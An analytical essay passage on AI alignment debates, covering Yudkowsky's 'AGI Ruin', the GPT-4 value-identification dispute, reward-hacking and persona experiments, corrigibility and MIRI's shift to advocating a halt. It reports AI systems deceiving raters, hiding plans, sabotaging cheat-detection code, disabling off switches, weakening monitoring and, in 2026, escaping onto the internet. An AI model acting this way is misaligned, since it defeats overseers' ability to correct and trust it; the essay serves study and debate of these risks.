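In the 2013 post, an AI had bad goals either because programmers wrote down something too simple or because its utility function was random, and in both cases it pursued exactly the goal it had. By 2022 the leading AI systems were neural networks, which get their goals from training. An algorithm called gradient descent trains them by adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs score well on a chosen measure. Researchers therefore distinguish outer alignment, whether the measure rewards what people want, from inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues what the measure rewards.

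In points 16 to 22 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that both are unsolved. On the outer side, people make systematic mistakes when they rate an AI's answers, and an AI that learns to maximise their ratings learns to exploit those mistakes. It can also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the rating process. More generally, training rewards what sensors and scores register, and a webcam can show the right picture while something is wrong outside the frame.

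For inner alignment, Yudkowsky used human evolution as his example. Natural selection strictly optimised people for passing on their genes, but people don't pursue that as a goal, and they invented contraception once they knew enough. He concluded that training hard on an exact measure does not create a system that has the goal of maximising it. In point 17 he added that nobody has a general way to put a chosen property inside a system or check that it is there. Developers can only score behaviour, and a system with the wrong goals might behave well on purpose.

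Points 21 and 22 contain what Yudkowsky called the central result, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He argued that a fairly simple core of good reasoning works everywhere, which is why people could walk on the Moon without having evolved to do so. He saw no equally simple core that would carry good goals into new situations. This applies the Arbital article's contrast between facts and values to training. Complexity was the reason programmers could not write values down in the 2013 argument, and by 2022 it helped to explain why good behaviour in training might not last. In point 24 he also rejected the plan of building an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, because he thought this goal was too complicated to teach on a first try.

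The newer argument relies less on the two value theses. If nobody can give an AI a chosen goal, even a simple one such as making diamonds is out of reach, and the complexity of human values only adds to the difficulty. Fragility also matters less, since by 2022 Yudkowsky was asking only that some people survive. The argument depends much more on how training works. He offered evolution as the one known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, but a single case is weak evidence for a general rule about gradient descent.

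### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had undermined part of MIRI's case. He distinguished between understanding human values, having a usable function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and caring about the scores. He called producing the function the value identification problem. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and anybody could ask it to. It also usually did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett concluded that value identification was turning out easier than MIRI had said, and that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

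A good deal of text supports his view. The 2013 post uses the complexity of value as a premise in arguing that Friendly AI is difficult. According to Arbital, it is difficult because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify." In a paper on value learning, Nate Soares, a leading MIRI researcher, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task." In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for fictional AI and explained that the room flooded because Mickey's instructions left out most of what Mickey cared about.

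Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said he had never, since 1996, thought that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes mattered because someone had to get all of it into the AI's preferences, a different and much harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which a working machine might need but which were never the obstacle to building one.

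Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave evidence for this reading. Soares had already warned in the abstract of his paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky had described an AI that wants to produce smiles, discusses its plans with its programmers in English, and realises that they would object to some of them. It understands them well enough to hide what it is doing. The wording of the 2013 post also supports this reading, since Yudkowsky places the problem in the AI's "goal system" and "final preferences."

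Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people, and had written so more than once. He claimed that with a usable function, developers would only have to get an AI to care about the output of a particular program, which is a simple target, instead of something enormously complicated. When the argument resumed in 2024, Yudkowsky replied that a function has to exist physically somewhere. If the scores come from a person pressing a button, a powerful AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces high scores. Barnett thought developers could prevent this by keeping control of the scoring and using other AI tools to check the results.

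Yudkowsky admitted that he and his colleagues at MIRI had not expected GPT-4. One of those colleagues said they had not predicted that AI would become so good at language before it could match people in general science, and that this had led them to update some of their models of AI. Bensinger also conceded that "value specification" was a confusingly vague term. Since 2014, MIRI had used it for whatever part of the problem remained after one could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. The institute considered that part fairly small but not trivial.

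Barnett seems right that MIRI presented specifying values as a real difficulty, and Yudkowsky seems right that it was not the main one. GPT-4 weakens the 2013 story in which programmers write down a crude goal, because programmers can now refer to a model's detailed knowledge of what people want. But it doesn't refute the complexity thesis. As Bensinger pointed out, GPT-4 learned many complicated things, so learning human values doesn't show that they are simple. GPT-4's good judgment about everyday cases also doesn't show that its judgments would hold up if a superintelligence searched for the outcomes they rate highest, which is where fragility would matter most.

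### Whether knowledge makes good goals likelier

Another participant in the 2023 discussion asked how complex human values are relative to what an AI already knows, rather than in absolute terms. An AI that already knows what people value needs little extra information to specify those values as its goal. But the same knowledge makes other goals easy to specify too.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Let $K(g \mid W)$ be the number of bits it takes to point to a goal $g$, given the AI's model of the world $W$. Suppose human values take 100 bits and a rival goal takes 80. If training favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit, then

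$$\frac{P(\text{rival})}{P(\text{human values})} = \frac{2^{-80}}{2^{-100}} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

A better world model helps only if it narrows the gap between the two figures. If it cuts both by 50 bits, to 50 and 30, the rival is still about a million times more likely.

The calculation assumes that the AI has a single goal, separate from its knowledge, that training selects goals by their length in bits, and that both goals fit the training data equally well. The last assumption could hold if an AI with the rival goal behaved as its trainers wanted during training to avoid correction. If the rival goal led to worse scores, 20 bits of such evidence would cancel its advantage. Nobody has measured the two lengths in a real system. If they were swapped, the same formula would give odds of a million to one in favour of human values.

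### What training changes

Experiments can test part of the disagreement by checking whether training on one behaviour changes an AI more broadly. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests on tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also started to misbehave in ways they hadn't rewarded. When they asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

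Ordinary safety training with chat-style conversations only partly repaired the model, which then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is close to what Yudkowsky warned about in point 17, since the developers had fixed the behaviour they scored and left other behaviour unchanged.

Another result from the same work is more encouraging. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The rewarded actions were practically the same, so the difference came from what those actions implied about the kind of system that performs them. Training evidently shapes general dispositions as well as specific behaviour, and developers have some influence over which ones. This does not establish that the dispositions are values in Yudkowsky's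 sense, meaning goals that would survive a large gain in ability.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of problem by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad examples, such as the insecure code that had made it malicious in earlier work. One pattern of activity, which they called a toxic persona, strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the problem. Further training on a few hundred good examples also restored good behaviour. Researchers can therefore sometimes find and change an important inner property of a model, which Yudkowsky said in 2022 nobody could do in any general way. However, they found this one after the bad behaviour was visible, in a model that was not trying to hide it.

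### Whether trained goals will be alien

The toxic persona was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that the model learned it from human writing. This fits the criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that training will produce strange preferences that almost certainly won't match ours. The critics run a company that develops AI to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer.

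Barnett and colleagues criticised the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can only change the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They consider gradient descent more like the learning that happens inside a brain. Children raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, for example, usually come to condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence of alien drives incidents that include blackmail, cheating, flattery and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler." Barnett and colleagues replied that these are all recognisably human vices.

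Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour from a language model is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to imitate people and then to be a pleasant product. That is reasonable, but it also weakens their own list, because imitation can explain a model's cruelty as well as its kindness, and neither reveals much about alien goals underneath. The critics' position also has a gap, because human-like vices are not reassuring in something much more powerful than any human, and agreement with people in ordinary conversations does not show what a system would do with far more power and stranger options.

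## The two lemmas and the strategy drawn from them

### Indirect normativity

Yudkowsky's answer to complexity and fragility was indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what people value instead of following a list written by its makers. His own version, from 2004, is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An AI using CEV would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. The happiness-maximising AI in the 2013 post would turn up everyone's pleasure centres, but an AI using CEV would first predict how people would judge that future if they fully understood it. Most would presumably object that they also want friends, achievements and a true picture of the world, so the AI would look for something better. The procedure can be short even if values are complex, because the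 AI would find values such as friendship by studying people, even if its makers hadn't thought of them.

The makers still have to get the procedure right, which means deciding whose wishes count, how far to correct someone's beliefs before the result stops being that person's wish, and what to do when idealised people disagree. Mistakes here could do as much harm as gaps in a list of goals. Language models now predict ordinary human judgments well, as the GPT-4 dispute highlighted, but that doesn't settle any of these choices.

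By 2022 Yudkowsky considered CEV too complicated for a first project. In point 24 of "AGI Ruin" he called an AI built to carry out CEV a "Sovereign", because it would run the future without accepting any human attempt to stop it, so nobody could repair it afterwards. His objection to attempting CEV first leaves open whether CEV is the right ideal.

### Corrigibility

The other approach in point 24 is a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but lets them correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky considered this less hopeless than CEV, but still "lethally unworkable", because staying switched on helps with almost any goal (point 23).

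An example with invented numbers shows why a simple repair fails. A robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press its off switch first. Its designers award $s$ points for being shut down. The robot can leave the switch alone, disable it, or get itself shut down on purpose:

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.9 + 0.1s, \qquad EU(\text{disable}) = 1, \qquad EU(\text{seek shutdown}) = s$$

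If $s$ is below 1, the robot disables the switch. If $s$ is above 1, it tries to get someone to press the switch, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. It has no preference only when $s$ is exactly 1.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues examined a general way of keeping an agent at that balance point, by adjusting its scores so that it always expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the switch. They found that an agent indifferent to the switch also has no reason to keep it working. If the agent builds a second machine, it will leave out the switch if that saves a little effort. In 2022 Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had never found a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to cause its own shutdown.

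Yudkowsky compared training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic and then getting it to answer 555 to the sum 222 + 222. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but a system that really understands arithmetic will tend to lose it on new ones. The comparison fits an agent that derives all its actions from one goal. Trained networks may instead defer to people out of something more like habit, which doesn't need a goal to justify it. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring show that such habits can fail during routine work, but not that failure is inevitable.

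Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal conflicts with it. In *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, one participant called this the most promising approach for AI roughly like today's. The same participant doubted that anyone could build a reasonably robust version within a year, even if they could measure corrigibility, and guessed that it would take five years and one to three major insights.

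Yudkowsky's standard for success fell along with these hopes, and he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He still thought there was a threshold, with nearly all the difficulty lying in getting the risk of killing everyone below near-certainty. A project that managed this, he thought, could probably bring the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. The fragility of value matters less under this standard because the AI only has to do one job and then stop, leaving people to decide the rest. A Sovereign with slightly wrong values would impose them on the future permanently.

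### A billion self-modifications

The extra difficulty in Yudkowsky's second lemma comes mainly from keeping an AI's goals the same while it rewrites itself. Suppose each rewrite has a small, independent chance $\varepsilon$ of corrupting the goals. The chance that they survive $n$ rewrites is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-billion risk of losing its goals each time, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving. To raise that to 99%, the risk per rewrite must be about one in a hundred billion. Testing can't establish a risk that small, so MIRI looked for proofs. The calculation is too pessimistic if the AI can notice and repair its own errors.

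In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that the action serves its goal. They wanted it to be able to approve a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's proofs in advance, since a smarter successor will find proofs that the agent can't foresee. It needs a general guarantee that whatever $T$ proves is true. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", it needs

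$$T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi \quad \text{for every statement } \varphi.$$

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes this impossible for any useful system. If $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. A system that proved $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every statement $\varphi$ would therefore prove every statement, including that a disastrous action is safe. The agent can safely approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor must in turn choose one with a still weaker system, so each generation can trust less reasoning than the last.

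MIRI's researchers found partial ways round the obstacle. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future beliefs. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and trusting one's future beliefs does not guarantee keeping one's goals. The approach also assumes an agent with explicit goals and rules of inference, which today's neural networks don't have. A less formal version of the worry still applies to them, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

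### The first critical try

By 2022 the difficulty that mattered most to Yudkowsky was the lack of second chances. In "AGI Ruin" he wrote that people could solve alignment the way science usually solves problems if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But once an AI can kill everyone, people can't learn from a fatal mistake. Suppose each design has an independent 5% chance of working. Trying 50 designs gives a $1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ chance of finding one that works, compared with 5% for a single try.

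Yudkowsky accepted that developers would learn from practising on weaker systems, but argued that some problems appear only at dangerous levels of capability. An AI that has no real chance of overpowering its makers never faces the choice of whether to try, so safe tests can only imitate that choice. In his 2022 reply, Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but thought Yudkowsky greatly underrated how much people could learn from earlier experiments and failures.

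Events in 2026 offer some support for both views. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) recounts how agents inside OpenAI began getting out onto the internet in May and were hacking other companies by July. Everyone survived, and outside investigators could study what had happened, which is the kind of warning Christiano expected. But earlier failures help only if developers notice them in time and respond. OpenAI did not disclose the problem until the end of July, and the first account made it look much milder than it was.

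### Starting basic research early

MIRI followed the first strategic implication of the 2013 post for about seven years. From 2013 it worked mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised agents, including its work on self-modification and corrigibility. In 2017 it began a second programme with much more engineering. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), this programme aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. The researchers hoped to build parts of a mind whose workings they could understand.

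In December 2020 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the theory was flawed, or the problem was too hard. The researchers stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly for the time left before AGI and that a new approach might do better.

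The verdict concerned the 2017 programme, and MIRI continued some work on agent foundations. The same update highlighted two pieces of public research from that year, a new mathematical framework for describing agents and a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses are false. Because MIRI kept most of the 2017 work secret, outsiders can't judge which of Soares's explanations is right. The failure shows that one small group couldn't make an unusual approach work in about four years. It is weaker evidence about how hard alignment is for a larger field using other methods, although MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

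### From getting there first to stopping everyone

The second strategic implication was that a careful project had to build self-improving AI before a sloppy one did. In 2013 the goal was a Friendly AI that would shape the whole future. MIRI's researchers later turned to the more limited aim of an AI that performs a "pivotal act", one large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

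In points 4 to 7 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expected that two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Building only a weak, safe AI would not help, because another developer would soon build a stronger one. The safe AI must therefore do something big enough to end the race. Yudkowsky's usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, though he said he didn't advocate this and used it only to indicate how much power was necessary. He concluded that no AI could be weak enough to be harmless by default and still strong enough for the task.

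Christiano rejected the idea that safety depends on one decisive act. He thought aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period in more ordinary ways, for instance by speeding up alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risks. Like the 2013 plan, his alternative requires the developers with the safest systems to stay near the front, but it doesn't require one project to win.

By then Yudkowsky had little hope that anyone would carry out a pivotal act. On 1 April 2022 he had published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes it as only ostensibly an April Fool's joke, and its opening line declares it obvious that humanity won't solve alignment "or even try very hard". Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival,

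$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. So people who expect to fail still have a reason to do useful work, but no special reason to gamble on desperate measures.

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that governments should shut down large AI training runs. MIRI's 2024 strategy update summarises the article as a call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium under an international agreement with "actual teeth". The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* lists military strikes on rogue data centres among his proposals. Less than a year before the TIME article, in point 4 of "AGI Ruin", he had argued that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI. He wrote that even if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the deadline unless hardware and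 software progress both stopped across the whole Earth, which is close to what the TIME article proposed to attempt.

MIRI adopted this aim as an institution in 2023. In the 2024 update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, made an international halt the top priority. Public communication would support that goal, and research would probably have a lower priority than either. If governments weren't ready to stop, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop later.

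MIRI's new strategy puts stopping other builders ahead of research, the reverse of the 2013 post, but it rests on the same premise, that nobody knows how to build such an AI safely. MIRI now applies that premise to everyone. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it doesn't matter whether the "good guys" or the "bad guys" build superintelligence. MIRI has therefore also abandoned the post's second implication, since a head start doesn't help a careful project that can't succeed either.

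MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It was also more hopeful about politics. The TIME article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and a US Senate forum opened by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to.

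### Objections to both strategies

Lisa Thiergart, who helped with the 2024 update, disagreed in a footnote. She supported a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI was better placed to contribute research in the longer term. She wanted more empirical work and better safety standards, and expected more from persuading scientists and AI companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

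A commenter on the update thought MIRI was giving up on alignment too soon. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to it, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein changed the question. This is a good argument against treating alignment as hopeless, but a weaker one against a halt, because a halt would also give researchers more time to find new approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use that time to find ways to make human beings smarter, because they think people shouldn't attempt alignment at all at their present level of ability.

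Others worried that MIRI could lose credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress. One person replying from MIRI's side conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. The case for a halt therefore depends partly on the technical evidence, even though MIRI now does much less technical work.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, thinks the original plan was a mistake regardless of the technical difficulty. In *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), he argues that a small team working fast and in secret can't reliably find its own errors, especially on philosophical questions that only one member has thought about deeply. Cryptographers have published proofs that their systems were secure, invited the whole field to check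 them, and still discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. Dai also sees no legitimate way for such a team to make a decision that would affect everyone. He considers it lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short of working, because a nearly successful attempt might have destroyed the world.

One participant replied that a team could try to solve the problem and refuse to build anything unless it succeeded. If someone else was going to build AGI anyway, the team might then be right to go first with a real solution. MIRI's record gives this reply some support, because its leaders recognised in 2020 that their project wasn't working. But it is much easier to recognise that a project has stalled than to spot a hidden flaw in one that seems to have succeeded. Dai's criticism is strongest in the second case, and it draws on the second lemma, since the higher the standard a Friendly AI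 must meet, the less anyone should trust a small, hurried team to certify that it has met it.

Another participant questioned whether the plan had sped up the race. DeepMind's founders pursued a different technical approach and probably never saw MIRI as a rival. Yudkowsky's publicity for the subject may have contributed more to the race. According to Dai, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind ten years later after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel.

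### MIRI's position in 2026

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *The Problem*, a free introduction from MIRI by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), makes a similar case and concludes that sufficiently aggressive policy could still avert the catastrophe. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would ban the development of superintelligence and limit the computing power developers may use. The team also answered the objection that countries would cheat with secret projects.

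In May 2026 MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods, a less absolute claim than the book's title. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), by the end of June its staff were giving long interviews and appearing on television, and its governance team had six new papers ready to present at a conference.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien published a review on 16 September 2026 to mark the book's first anniversary, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies and asked readers to pass them on, because it needed "all hands on deck". It was now trying to reach anyone who might help persuade governments to stop the race.
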